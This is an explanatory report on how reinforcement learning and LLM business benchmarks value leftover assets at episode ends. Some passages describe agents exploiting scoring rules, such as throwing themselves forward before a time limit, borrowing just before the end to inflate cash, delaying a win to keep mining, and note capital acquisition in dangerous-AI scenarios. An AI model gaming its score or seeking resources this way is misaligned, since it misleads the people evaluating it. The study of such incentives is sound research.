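Setting the final potential to zero leaves the best policy unchanged but can still mislead an agent that is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a potential that measured the remaining distance to the goal, so it was negative everywhere except at the end. In one of their grids, stepping into lava ended the episode and so raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earned about 0.5 in extra reward, while a step in the right direction earned at most 0.12. Early in training, 53% of episodes with this potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Dying was never the best policy, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total however the episode ends, but the agents had to learn that. An agent in debt faces the same problem if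 the potential is net worth, because an early bankruptcy that ends the episode gives it an extra reward equal to the debt.

Researchers disagree about whether the potential should also be set to zero when an episode stops only because time runs out. Müller and Kudenko set it to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave it unchanged because the task itself has not ended. Their limit is 324 steps, so the leftover term, discounted to the start of the episode, has a weight of only about 4%, and their potential is also small. If the potential were a net worth in dollars, 4% of it could easily outweigh the task reward. The unchanged potential does cancel if the learning algorithm adds an accurate estimate of later reward at the cut-off, because that estimate includes the potential that the next step would have subtracted.

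## How are terminal values learned?

When a simulation stops a business on day 365, nobody observes what the business would have earned on day 366. Learning algorithms can use their own estimate of later reward instead. Whether they should depends on why the episode stopped.

### Real endings and cut-offs

*Termination* is a real end to the task, such as checkmate or bankruptcy, after which the agent can earn no more reward. *Truncation* cuts off a task that would have continued, usually because the simulation reached a time limit.

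Many algorithms learn a value function one step at a time. Let v̂(s) be the current estimate of the reward still to come from state s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, the algorithm computes a target y and moves v̂(s) a little closer to it. In the middle of an episode, y is r + γv̂(s′). This is *bootstrapping*, which means using a learned estimate of later reward in place of reward that the algorithm has not observed. On the last step, the target depends on the kind of ending:

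Termination: y = r

Truncation: y = r + γv̂(s′)

Suppose a shop earns 200 on day 365, and the algorithm estimates that it would earn another 5,000 from its closing state, including its remaining stock. With γ = 0.99, the target is 200 if the shop closes for good and 5,150 if only the simulation stops. In the second case, v̂ serves as the terminal function S, but it is learned from experience instead of set by the designer. If the estimate is accurate, the agent learns the best plan for the longer problem.

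The estimate affects only what the agent learns and is not part of the environment's reward or the agent's score. An agent that learns from the truncation target keeps its shelves full on the last day, so if leftover stock doesn't count toward the score, it will score slightly lower than an agent that sold out.

### One grid, three agents

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much the choice of target matters. In one of their tasks, an agent starts on a random square of a small grid and has three steps. One corner pays 50 points and the opposite corner pays 20. Each move costs 1 point, and standing still is free. They trained three versions of the same algorithm:

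| Agent | Target when time runs out | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | r | Head for the nearest goal, even if there is no time to reach it |
| Time-aware (sees the steps left) | r | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stand still |
| Partial-episode bootstrapping | r + γv̂(s′) | Always head for the 50-point goal |

The second agent's behaviour is right if the task really lasts three steps, and the third agent's is right if the limit exists only for training. The standard agent's behaviour is wrong in both cases. It cannot tell its last step from its first, so for the same square it sometimes learns from a target that includes later reward and sometimes from one that doesn't. Its estimate settles between the two, too high for a three-step task and too low for an endless one.

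Time-awareness lets an agent exploit a real deadline. In another task from Pardo and colleagues, the agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump into a trap, which gives 1 point on entry and then takes away 1 point per step forever. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, and only an agent that sees the time can learn it. Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot had 300 steps to travel as far as possible, and the time-aware version learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A shop that sells off its stock in the last three days exploits its deadline in the same way.

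When the real task has no deadline, this behaviour is a fault, and bootstrapping at the cut-off removes it. After training this way on 200-step episodes, the one-legged robot could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, which had no natural end, agents had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the standard one. These tests reward endurance, so they favour the agent that learned to continue, whereas the photo finish would be an advantage in a test that ended after 300 steps.

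Correct targets also make training more stable. Many algorithms store past steps in a buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Earlier work found that a large buffer could badly slow learning on a grid task with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they bootstrapped at the time limit, buffer size hardly mattered. Reda, Tao and van de Panne tested the same change with a different algorithm and physics simulator in *Learning to Locomote* (2020). Performance improved significantly, most of all for two simulated bodies that often reached the time limit without falling.

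### Flags in the software

An algorithm can choose the right target only if the environment reports why the episode stopped. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that reports termination when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, and truncation when time runs out. Its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, was for years the standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, but did not clearly separate the two. By default, Gymnasium applies a time limit from outside the environment and reports truncation when the limit expires. If a simulated job really ends on day 365, the designer therefore has to signal termination explicitly, and should show the agent how many days are left.

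Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, presents a library that computes learning targets quickly on graphics processors. It also keeps separate flags for the two endings. In simplified form, its one-step target is

y = r + γ(1 − d)v̂(s′)

where d is 1 at termination and 0 otherwise. At a truncation, however, the library cannot look up s′ itself. It stores episodes one after another, so the next state in memory is the start of the next episode. The user has to supply the value of the state in which the old episode stopped. If a program used the stored state by mistake, every final warehouse, full or empty, would receive the value of a newly opened shop. The agent could not influence that amount through its stock, so it would run the stock down just as if leftovers were worth nothing.

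### Plans that stop after half a second

Robots and chemical plants often use *model predictive control*. The controller simulates many sequences of actions over a short horizon, picks the one that scores best, carries out its first action and plans again. Like the production plans that ran stock down to zero, these plans are short-sighted if the score ignores everything beyond the horizon. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, explain that using an accurate value function to score the state at the end of each plan lets the controller account for everything after it.

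Jordana, Kleff and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control*, tested this on an industrial robot arm that had to move back and forth between two targets with a thin rod in the way. Each plan covered about half a second. Without a terminal cost, the arm tried to pass underneath the rod and got stuck. With a learned terminal cost, it lifted itself over the rod and reached the target. This path had a higher cost at first, but the controller chose it because the state at the end of the plan had a lower terminal cost. A shop makes the same kind of trade when it spends money now on stock for next week.

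Jordana and colleagues used a form of bootstrapping. They sampled situations, solved a five-step plan from each one and added the current estimate of the value of the state where the plan ended. They then fitted a neural network to the totals and repeated the process 500 times. Longer plans partly make up for errors in the network. In a simpler task, swinging up a pendulum, the total cost was 4.57 with one-step plans, 4.50 with ten-step plans and 4.41 with twenty-step plans.

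Controllers also performed better with learned terminal values in other studies. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions* (Li and Lee, 2026), adding a learned terminal cost to the controller of a simulated chemical reactor reduced tracking error by 77% to 86% in five sets of runs. In *TACTIC* (2026), a robot arm completed a maze task in 6 of 10 trials with a learned terminal value and in 2 of 10 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

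In finance, episodes can be pieces of a problem that has no end. Peng, Gong and He (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Financial Index Tracking*, trained an agent to run a fund that follows a stock index. Because there is only one history of the stock market to learn from, they cut it into overlapping episodes of about a year, each starting on a random date. The fund does not close when an episode ends, so they always value the final state with the current value network instead of setting its value to zero.

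The network takes a year of market data as input but not the fund's own portfolio, so two funds that finish in the same market with different holdings get the same terminal value. This does little harm if a fund can change its holdings cheaply. In a shop, though, it would make leftover stock worthless again, because bootstrapping counts assets only if the state includes them.

### Credit for tasks that may come later

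The estimates so far concern more of the same task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead credit the agent for *other* tasks it could still do. They wanted to stop agents from causing needless damage, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. A broken vase matters, they argue, because someone may later want to put flowers in it. Their extra reward in state s is

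β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i. Vᵢ(s) is the value of that task if it starts from state s. It equals γᴺ if the goal is N steps away and 0 if the agent can no longer reach it. D(s) is 1 when the episode ends and 1 − γ before that, because discounting by γ implies a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step. The agent therefore receives full credit for its remaining options when it reaches the final state. β sets the weight of future tasks. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent complete its current task. A larger β would make the current task not worth doing, as too high an L does in the eight-unit example.

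This reward created a new problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call an *interference incentive*. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. No future task can involve the sushi once it is eaten, so the agent took a longer route to its goal in order to push the dish off the belt. In the paper's simplest example, the first of two states permanently turns into the second unless the agent blocks the change. Blocking it keeps both states within reach. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains by blocking the change unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

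Their solution compares the agent with a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. The agent gets credit for a future task only once both it and an imaginary agent that started from the baseline's state would have reached the goal. Without randomness, the credit is the smaller of the two agents' values for the task. If a goal is 10 steps from the agent's state but 14 steps from the baseline's, the agent gets 0.99¹⁴, or 0.87, instead of 0.90. The agent gains nothing by saving sushi that the person would have eaten anyway.

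In these small grid worlds, the agent without a baseline interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both agents avoided all side effects in the three other environments where exact calculation was feasible. When a neural network estimated the future values, using a baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. Some side effects remained, with about one per episode in the hardest environment.

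The baseline also limits the reward for gathering resources. An agent that collects more than it would have had by doing nothing gets no extra credit for the tasks this makes easier. But it can still lose credit for having less than that amount. In the eight-unit example, doing nothing leaves 27 units, so if future tasks need those units, the agent gets full credit only if it spends none.

### What a learned value pays for

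A value function fitted only to task reward values a resource at the task reward the agent can expect to earn from it. In the eight-unit example, a well-trained estimate for the final 27 units is 27 points if a fourth and last decision follows, and zero if the units have no later use. The learned value reflects the units' instrumental value and includes no separate reward for having them.

It also values large holdings better than a fixed price does. In the shop that pays 0.9 a night for storage, the first leftovers are worth 5.1 each. With 500 units in stock and average sales of 50 a day, the 500th unit would wait about ten nights. Storing it would cost about 9 to save a purchase at 6, so its true value is about −3. A fixed salvage price would still value that unit at 5.1, while an accurate value function would give it a negative value.

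A learned terminal value depends on the reward used to fit it. If the environment rewards holdings every day, the value function includes those future rewards too, and bootstrapping passes them on. The future-task reward is a deliberate exception, since it gives credit for options that the current task may never use.

### Holdings outside the training data

An estimate is reliable only near states that the algorithm has seen. A network trained on stocks of up to 100 units has no data on the 500th unit and may extend the pattern, valuing that unit at 5.1 too. The agent also looks for actions with high estimates, so it tends to seek out overestimates. If the estimate mistakenly rises by more than 6 per unit over some range of large stocks, buying more at a price of 6 appears profitable.

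Time limits make this problem more likely. An agent that starts every episode with little capital usually holds the most on the last day, so the algorithm never observes what such large holdings later earn and has to value them using other estimates. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states widely when time limits prevent an agent from exploring everything. For a shop, this means starting some episodes with a full warehouse.

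The control studies show that learned terminal values can be unreliable outside the training data. When Jordana and colleagues turned the rod to new angles, the arm could no longer reliably find a way around it, but separate, fixed constraints kept it from hitting the rod. A simulated business would need an equivalent, such as a limit on credited stock. Hatch and Boots take their values from a map of states built by a planning algorithm, and they give an infinite penalty to any plan that ends too far from it. This keeps the controller from acting on wrong values far from the map, but the robot can get lost if something pushes it off the map.

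A milder remedy is to penalise uncertain estimates. Li and Lee's method estimates its own uncertainty, and they added three standard deviations to the predicted cost. They compared this with using the plain estimate and with subtracting three standard deviations, which favours unfamiliar states. Before the first setback in training, the average error fell to 19% of its starting level with the penalty, 54% with the plain estimate and 71% with the optimistic one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the penalty, because only those runs also rejected any new controller that performed worse than the last. In one case the plain estimate eventually did better, but only after several setbacks.

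### Values learned under another policy

A value function describes what a particular policy would earn. Suppose again that a fourth and last decision follows the cut-off, and that the estimate comes from a policy that spends half its units there and wastes the rest. That policy would earn 13.5 points from 27 units, so the estimate is 0.5 per unit. Because this is below the break-even value of 2/3, an agent that relies on the estimate spends everything at the third decision and loses 9 points. An estimate from a very skilled policy causes the opposite error in a less skilled agent, which saves resources that it will not use well.

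*Dream-MPC* (2026) tests such a mismatch on a simulated running dog. A value network trained without planning estimated the value of episodes played by a much stronger policy. It gave nearly the same value to all of them, and that value was far too low, apparently because its training had not included actions that led to such high returns. A version trained with planning, which had therefore explored more, still underestimated the returns but by much less.

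*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) documents the opposite error, persistent overestimates, in the same family of algorithms. These algorithms still perform well on some tasks, partly because planning H steps ahead multiplies the effect of value errors by at most γᴴ⁻¹. This guarantee is weak for short plans. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps, 91% of the effect can remain.

### Bootstrapping past a true ending

The last failure comes from setting the wrong flag. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the environment reports termination at the finish, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If the environment reports truncation, the agent slows down for a corner it will never reach and finishes later.

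The damage can be much greater when resources grow. Suppose the job in the eight-unit example really ends after three decisions, but the environment reports truncation and the agent cannot see which decision it is making. Once the algorithm has learned that a unit is worth 1 point, keeping it until it grows to 1.5 units looks better than spending it. With no discounting, the estimated value of a unit then rises to 1.5 points, then to 2.25, and so on without limit. The agent ends every episode with 27 units and no task points.

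## How do current agent benchmarks score leftover assets?

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups built simulated businesses to test agents based on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The agent reads reports, uses software tools to order stock or set prices, and decides when to move on to the next day. The groups chose very different rules for valuing the agent's leftover assets.

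### Seven scoring rules

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent's score is its net worth, which includes the cash it holds, the cash still in the machine, and unsold products at the wholesale price it paid. Vending-Bench 2, a later version from the authors' company, Andon Labs, covers a full year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, its headline score is the agent's final money balance, so unsold stock no longer counts.

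*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also values leftover stock at purchase cost, in a larger vending business. An agent runs 20 machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days. Its score is its cash plus the cost of every unexpired unit, including units still on their way from the supplier.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian et al., 2026) has the agent run an export shop for 30 days and credits leftover inventory at 85% of cost. It also credits 97% of receivables (money that customers owe) and 97% of escrow (money that the platform holds until a sale is final), then subtracts debts. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo et al., 2026), in which eight companies compete for 500 days, discounts stock much more steeply, crediting what is left at a liquidation price of about 31% of cost.

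*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the agent run up to four online stores for a year. The score is the sum of its bank account, its balance on the sales platform and its escrow, and excludes inventory. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, in which the agent manages a lending company's finances for eleven years. A lender has no inventory, so the score is cash plus five times the last twelve months' revenue, minus $5,000 for each time the agent uses a tool.

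The last column of the table compares the rules for leftover stock by how likely a sale must be before buying a unit raises the expected score. These thresholds follow from the newsvendor rule, assuming a unit costs $10, brings in $14 after fees if it sells, and costs nothing to store.

| Benchmark | Length | Stock that cost 100 counts for | What else counts | Chance of sale needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
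| Vending-Bench | Up to 2,000 messages | 100 | Cash, including cash in the machine | Any |
| AutoVend | 180 days | 100, or 0 if expired | Cash | Any |
| Business Arena | 30 days | 85 | Cash, 97% of escrow and receivables, minus debts | 27% |
| CEO Arena | 500 days | 31 | Cash | 63% |
| E-Commerce Bench | 365 days | 0 | Bank account, platform balance, escrow | 71% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One year | 0 | Money balance | 71% |
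| EnterpriseArena | 132 months | No stock | Cash, five times yearly revenue, minus tool costs | – |

These percentages apply to the final days, when an unsold unit becomes a leftover. Earlier in a run, an unsold unit can still be sold, so the rules differ much less.

All seven benchmarks test models that have already been trained, so the agent learns the terminal valuation from its instructions rather than through training rewards, as it did in the earlier sections. AutoVend's instructions explain that buying stock is neither a gain nor a loss in itself. CEO Arena's instructions tell the agent to compare an investment's payback period with the number of days left. An agent can plan around such a rule from the first day or overlook it.

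### When stock counts for nothing

An agent scored only on money should let its stock run out before the last day, like the shop with a terminal value of zero. The longer goods take to arrive and sell, the earlier it should stop ordering. Epoch AI notes that deliveries in Vending-Bench 2 can be late or fail altogether, which makes a late order riskier.

The timing is harder to judge in E-Commerce Bench. Fan and colleagues trace an order of 40 units that costs the agent 2,447 yuan on the first day and returns no spendable cash until day 16. For nine of those days the money is in escrow, where it already counts towards the score. The order therefore begins to raise the score after about a week, and an agent that places an order a few days before the end of the year loses most or all of what it paid.

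Discounting may not clear leftover stock. In some product categories, demand is highest at a public reference price, so a discount below that price reduces sales. Each store also has limited demand per day, so sales of one product reduce sales of similar ones. As a last resort, the agent can close a store and liquidate its stock for 10% of cost.

The rule values recent sales more generously. Refunds come out of escrow some days after the goods ship, but escrow counts in full at the end of the year, so a return that would have arrived in January never reduces the score. Before any effect of the agent's pricing, the goods' return rate ranged from about 5% to 21% across the models tested, so revenue from the last days of December is probably overstated by a similar share. Faster shipping normally lowers returns, but the agent has no reason to pay for it during those days.

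Leaving out stock also affects a second measure. Fan and colleagues rate solvency by the largest fall in total assets, as a share of their peak. If an agent spends 40,000 yuan on stock, its recorded total assets fall by 40,000 at once, even if it later sells everything at a profit. Until the goods sell, sound and wasteful purchases look the same on this measure. Some purchases do turn out to be wasteful. In one run, the model Qwen3.5-Plus filled four stores with stock in January, never sold enough to recover, and went bankrupt in May.

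### The same 85% every day

Business Arena values inventory left over after day 30 at 85% of cost. The agent can liquidate inventory at the same price on any earlier day, so the final credit equals what it would get by liquidating everything on the last evening.

Suppose an agent holds stock that cost $1,000. If it liquidates the stock on day 10, it receives $850 immediately. If it waits until day 30, it receives the same $850 but pays a daily holding charge of 0.5% of inventory value, or $5. Over 20 days the charge comes to $100, which leaves the agent with $750. An agent that is sure its stock will not sell should therefore liquidate at once.

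Selling the unit that costs $10 and brings in $14 earns $5.50 more than liquidating it, and holding it for another day costs 5 cents, so waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a sale that day is above about 1 in 110. Most stock has a higher chance than that, so early liquidation makes sense mainly when the agent has a better use for the cash. In one run, GPT-5.5 had no cash on day 19 and roughly $90,000 tied up in inventory, some of which had almost stopped selling. It liquidated the slow products, paused its advertising and reset its prices. If the $90,000 was the purchase cost, the stock would have counted for $76,500 had the run ended on day 19, slightly less than the starting capital of $80,000.

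The agent can sell receivables early for cash at a discount of 5% to 18%, while the final settlement deducts only 3%. An agent that waits therefore gets 2 to 15 cents more per dollar, unless it could have invested the cash profitably in the meantime. In the last few days it usually can't, because new stock has too little time to sell.

The rule also makes a small clearance sale worthwhile. If the proceeds are still in escrow at the end, selling a unit scores higher than keeping it whenever 97% of its price, after fees, exceeds 85% of its cost. The agent should therefore accept a modest loss on the last day, as long as the price is above about 88% of cost.

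Pan and colleagues chose these discounts to stop agents from treating unsold goods and unpaid invoices as free value, and to reward those that turn their purchases back into cash before the end. Their hand-written strategies switch to recovering cash late in the run. The best of these strategies reaches $436,195, while the best model averages $188,488.

Like any credit based on purchase cost, this one still hides most of the loss from a bad purchase. If the agent overpays by $2 for a unit that doesn't sell, it loses only 30 cents. How strongly this affects the models is unknown. Pan and colleagues compared careful and careless strategies for nine parts of the environment, but left out liquidation and loans because their effects are fixed and visible to the agent.

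### Eighty more units

AutoVend counts leftovers at full cost, so a purchase doesn't change the net assets in the agent's daily report. The purchase can still lead to a loss, because the warehouse charges 0.03 yuan per unit per day and expired goods lose all their value.

Both of these costs shrink as the end of the run approaches. Goods expire 30 or 90 days after they reach the warehouse, and delivery takes about three days. A product with a 30-day shelf life therefore cannot expire within the run if the agent orders it after about day 148. For a product with a 90-day shelf life, the cutoff is about day 88, which leaves more than half of the run after it. A product that would expire the morning after the run ends counts as much as a fresh one.

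An order placed on the last day doesn't even incur rent, because it never reaches the warehouse, but it still counts in full. The agent doesn't need money to place it, because its cash can fall below zero without interest. The size of the order therefore makes no difference to the score, as in the one-season problem when salvage value equals cost.

Labour is the one expense that an agent should cut back near the end. Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan, and leftover units count the same in the machine as in the warehouse. If a visit raises profit by 10 yuan a day, it pays for itself after four days of sales, so the last worthwhile visit is on day 177.

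Shi and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, kept buying goods it didn't need. Between days 136 and 169, it placed the same order for 21 products six times. Some needed restocking, but others had no sales in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one unsold product when the agent ordered 80 more.

The 80 extra units cost the agent almost nothing. Rent for them was 2.40 yuan a day, or about 22 yuan by the end of the run if they arrived on day 172, compared with this model's average final net assets of 91,520 yuan. Buying them did not reduce net assets, because they could not expire before the run ended and were counted at full cost. If leftovers were worth nothing and each unit cost 3 yuan, the order would have lost a further 240 yuan. Rent on the existing stock was higher, at about 65 yuan a day, but the agent could avoid it only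 by discarding the goods and writing off their cost.

Shi and colleagues read this as poor planning for inventory costs, and the details support them. The agent repeated an entire shopping list, including both useful and useless products, which suggests that it did not check the warehouse product by product. In another run, the same model tried to restock several machines on day 170, and all 49 of its requests failed because the warehouse lacked those products. It had seen only the total stock of 4,701 units. Shi and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and make no claim about how common such mistakes are.

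Something similar happened in the highest-scoring run of the original Vending-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered new products whenever the machine ran low, even when it had stock in storage, and the storage filled up during the run. Backlund and Petersson consider this somewhat mismanaged, but the scoring rule did not penalise it. Of ten runs by the two best models, seven increased their net worth, but only one finished with more money than the initial $500. The rest of the gain was in stock or in cash not yet collected from the machine. The run with the most money did not have the highest net worth, so a score based on the money balance, as in Vending-Bench 2, would have ranked a different run first.

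### Removing the credit in CEO Arena

CEO Arena's liquidation price of 31% gives agents a good reason to sell their stock before the end, and the best ones did. In a middling run by GPT-6 Astra, the top-scoring model, the agent cancelled all reordering on day 490. Over the last ten days it bought nothing, took in $39,775 and spent $5,840. It finished with 53 units, worth $817 at liquidation. The company ended $68,228 above its starting value, and half of that gain arrived as cash during those ten days, although the agent had paid for the goods earlier.

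In one run, Doubao Seed 1.8, the lowest-scoring model, did the opposite. On day 105, it raised its reorder targets for two products to 10,000 units each. The company spent $469,372 on stock the next day and was bankrupt by day 110, holding goods with a liquidation value of $151,610. Its score was about −$364,000. Valued at full cost, the same goods would have counted for about $490,000. Even with its starting stock also valued at full cost, the bankrupt company would have finished only about $60,000 below where it began.

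To check how much the credit mattered overall, Yan and colleagues recalculated all 216 company scores from their 27 main markets without it. The table shows average scores in thousands of dollars. "Rule CEO" is a fixed policy that does not use a language model.

| Agent | Score | Credit for leftovers | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116.94 | 1.09 | 115.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.44 | 1.36 | 97.08 |
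| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.04 | 2.63 | 5.41 |
| Rule CEO | −47.30 | 4.00 | −51.30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.50 | 9.70 | −124.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.79 | 5.03 | −124.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.33 | 5.42 | −164.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.36 | 15.86 | −330.22 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.88 | 12.02 | −446.90 |

Removing the credit did not change the ranking of the nine agents, though it cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash from $5,290 to $600. Most of the other gaps are far larger than any agent's average credit, so the leftovers made little difference. Crediting them at full cost would roughly triple the amounts in the third column but still not change the order.

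The credit mattered more when Yan and colleagues measured how agents affect their competitors. They replaced one agent with Rule CEO and compared everyone's scores. Removing the credit didn't change the sign of any of the 56 average effects of one agent on another, or of the eight average effects on the whole market, but it did change the sign of 4 of the 168 effects on a competitor in single markets. Some effects also changed considerably in size. The eight companies together scored an average of $89,660 less with GPT-5.6 Sol than with Rule CEO in its place, but only $48,990 less when the credit was removed.

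In one market, Doubao scored $151,190 less with DeepSeek V4 Pro present than with Rule CEO in its place, and credit for leftover assets accounts for $150,810 of the difference. Doubao went bankrupt both times. With DeepSeek V4 Pro it lasted until day 304 and had little stock left, while with Rule CEO it failed on day 110 with a full warehouse. The earlier failure therefore received the higher score.

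Yan and colleagues rescored recorded runs and did not run any agent under a changed rule. The agents had made their decisions knowing that stock would count, and the cash from late sales stayed in the score. The ranking does not depend on the leftovers themselves, but the agents might have bought less if they had been told that leftovers were worthless. Anyone who wants to test motive by removing salvage value would need new runs in which the agents are told this.

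### Assets that pay off later

CEO Arena gives no terminal value to production capacity, customer goodwill, unfinished projects or the knowledge that improves a company's products. These are harder to value than stock, which has a market price, but some would last well beyond the end of the episode. About 80% of a company's knowledge would remain after 500 days without new spending, and half of the goodwill from an advertisement on day 473 remains on day 500.

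Because research pays off slowly, the agent should stop investing in it long before it stops buying stock. The largest research project costs $75,000 and typically takes 150 days, so it will probably finish too late to affect the score if the agent starts it after about day 350. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and describe the score as a gain in liquidation value over a limited period.

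At least one agent took the rule into account. On day 231 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its notes, "Don't keep unused capacity just for terminal value", and reduced its capacity. The reduction cost $1,000 and saved $130 a day from day 238, or about $34,000 by the end of the run. Reducing capacity would have been sensible in a continuing business too, as long as demand stayed low.

EnterpriseArena is the only one of the seven benchmarks that values future earnings. Its score includes five times yearly revenue, a multiple based on typical valuations of financial technology companies, so it is a rough estimate of continuation value. A dollar of revenue in the last year adds about six dollars to the score, five through the multiple and one as cash, while a dollar earned earlier adds only one. The agent can do little directly to raise last-year revenue, because each month it may close the books,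 try to raise capital or do nothing, and none of these actions sets prices or decides how much to lend.

The agent has much more influence over cash, and the formula that Han and colleagues published in March 2026 counts all cash, whatever its source, without subtracting debt or the claims of new shareholders. If the company borrows $10 million shortly before the end and repayment falls due after the last month, the score rises by $10 million, less a few months of interest. Business Arena prevents this by subtracting loans at face value.

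The results suggest that most of the score comes from outside capital. Two finance professionals who ran the company for comparison raised $207 million on average and finished with $137 million in cash, which made up about 90% of their average score of $152 million. The company started with $15 million, so it used up about $85 million over the eleven years, including payments on its debt. Raising money still took skill, because the score is zero if cash ever falls below zero, and only 16% of the language models' runs survived to the end.

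### Skill and motive

These benchmarks are designed to measure business skill, not motives. Vending-Bench comes closest to a safety test. Backlund and Petersson note that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital, and they present the benchmark partly as a measure of that ability, which is different from a tendency to seek capital without being asked. In AutoVend and CEO Arena, the agent is instructed to maximise a total that includes stock, so an agent that finishes with a full warehouse may just be following its instructions, well or badly.

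## What happens when agents are paid for holding useful assets?

The language models in the business benchmarks were already trained when they were told how leftover resources would count. In several video games, researchers instead trained agents from scratch with rewards for gathering resources, so the reward's effects on learning are visible.

### Mining without an army

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which two players mine minerals and gas, construct buildings and raise armies to try to destroy all of each other's buildings. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) made the game a reinforcement learning environment with a choice of two rewards. The first was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The second was the change at each step in the game's built-in score, which adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises this score,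 and losing units or buildings lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged because each purchase adds as much to the score as it cost. Without discounting, rewarding these changes is equivalent to valuing the player's final holdings at purchase cost, much as AutoVend does.

The agents played against the easiest built-in opponent, and a game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a tie. For each method, Vinyals and colleagues ran 100 experiments of 600 million steps each, with randomly drawn hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). No agent learned to win a game. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses avoided defeat by lifting its buildings off the ground and moving them out of range until time ran out. Most agents trained on the score kept their initial workers mining and built nothing.

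The score gave the agents no reason to hoard minerals instead of buying units. More workers would have mined faster, and buying them did not lower the score, so an agent that was good at raising its score would have expanded. Agents were similarly passive in a smaller task where the only objective was to collect minerals and gas, and only the best agent of one design learned to build more workers. It averaged 3,978 points, compared with 6,880 for a novice human and 7,566 for a professional. Weak learning therefore explains much of the passive mining. It also helps explain the lack of victories, since the agents trained on wins and losses never won either.

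A stronger agent could exploit a fault in the score. Winning ends the game, which also stops the mining, so while there are still minerals to collect and the opponent poses no threat, an agent can score higher by leaving one enemy building standing until the 30 minutes are up.

### Stronger learners

In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) made the game easier to learn by using a small map and two types of soldier, and by replacing single clicks with short sequences of actions taken from expert games. Their agents won more than 99% of games against the easiest opponent and 93% against the hardest one that doesn't cheat, and a reward for winning was enough against weak opponents.

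When Pang and colleagues trained an agent on the built-in score instead, its score and win rate did not always rise together. An agent trying to raise its score could miss its best chance to attack, which is a milder form of the fault described above. They showed this only for one kind of agent against an opponent at the second-lowest difficulty level.

However, their best reward also rewarded the agent for its workers, soldiers and buildings. It added a final reward for winning and a penalty for taking too long, which counteracts the incentive to delay winning. Against the hardest non-cheating opponent, a reward of this kind worked better than one for winning alone, so rewarding useful assets can help an agent learn to use them.

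*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) comes closer to separating the effect of the reward from that of weak learning. In one task, set in the simplified strategy game μRTS, the agent had to build as many combat units as possible. Some agents earned 7 points for each combat unit, plus 1 point for each resource harvested, each resource delivered and each building constructed. These agents mined everything first and started building combat units only when nothing was left to mine.

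Huang and Ontañón also trained pairs of learners on shared experience, as Cipollone and colleagues did. A helper learned from all the rewards, while the main agent was rewarded only for combat units. The main agent mostly carried out the helper's actions at first, then gradually chose more of its own. When this handover was short, the main agent learned to mine and build at the same time. In a typical game it had three combat units by time 890, compared with 1,410 for an agent trained on all the rewards. Both methods averaged about 9.5 combat units per game, so rewarding harvesting delayed the use of resources without reducing it. The delay would matter against an opponent that attacked early.

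A harder task was to defeat an opponent that moved largely at random. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, average results over ten training runs were −0.07 for agents trained only on the outcome, 0.08 for agents trained on a mixture of payments, and 0.52 for the best version of the paired method. That version also learned only from wins and losses, using the same basic algorithm, so the game's difficulty alone does not explain the weaker result of the agents trained on payments. But the paired method's results ranged from −0.06 to 0.52 depending on its settings. The payments also covered attacks and moves towards the enemy base, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of paying for resources.

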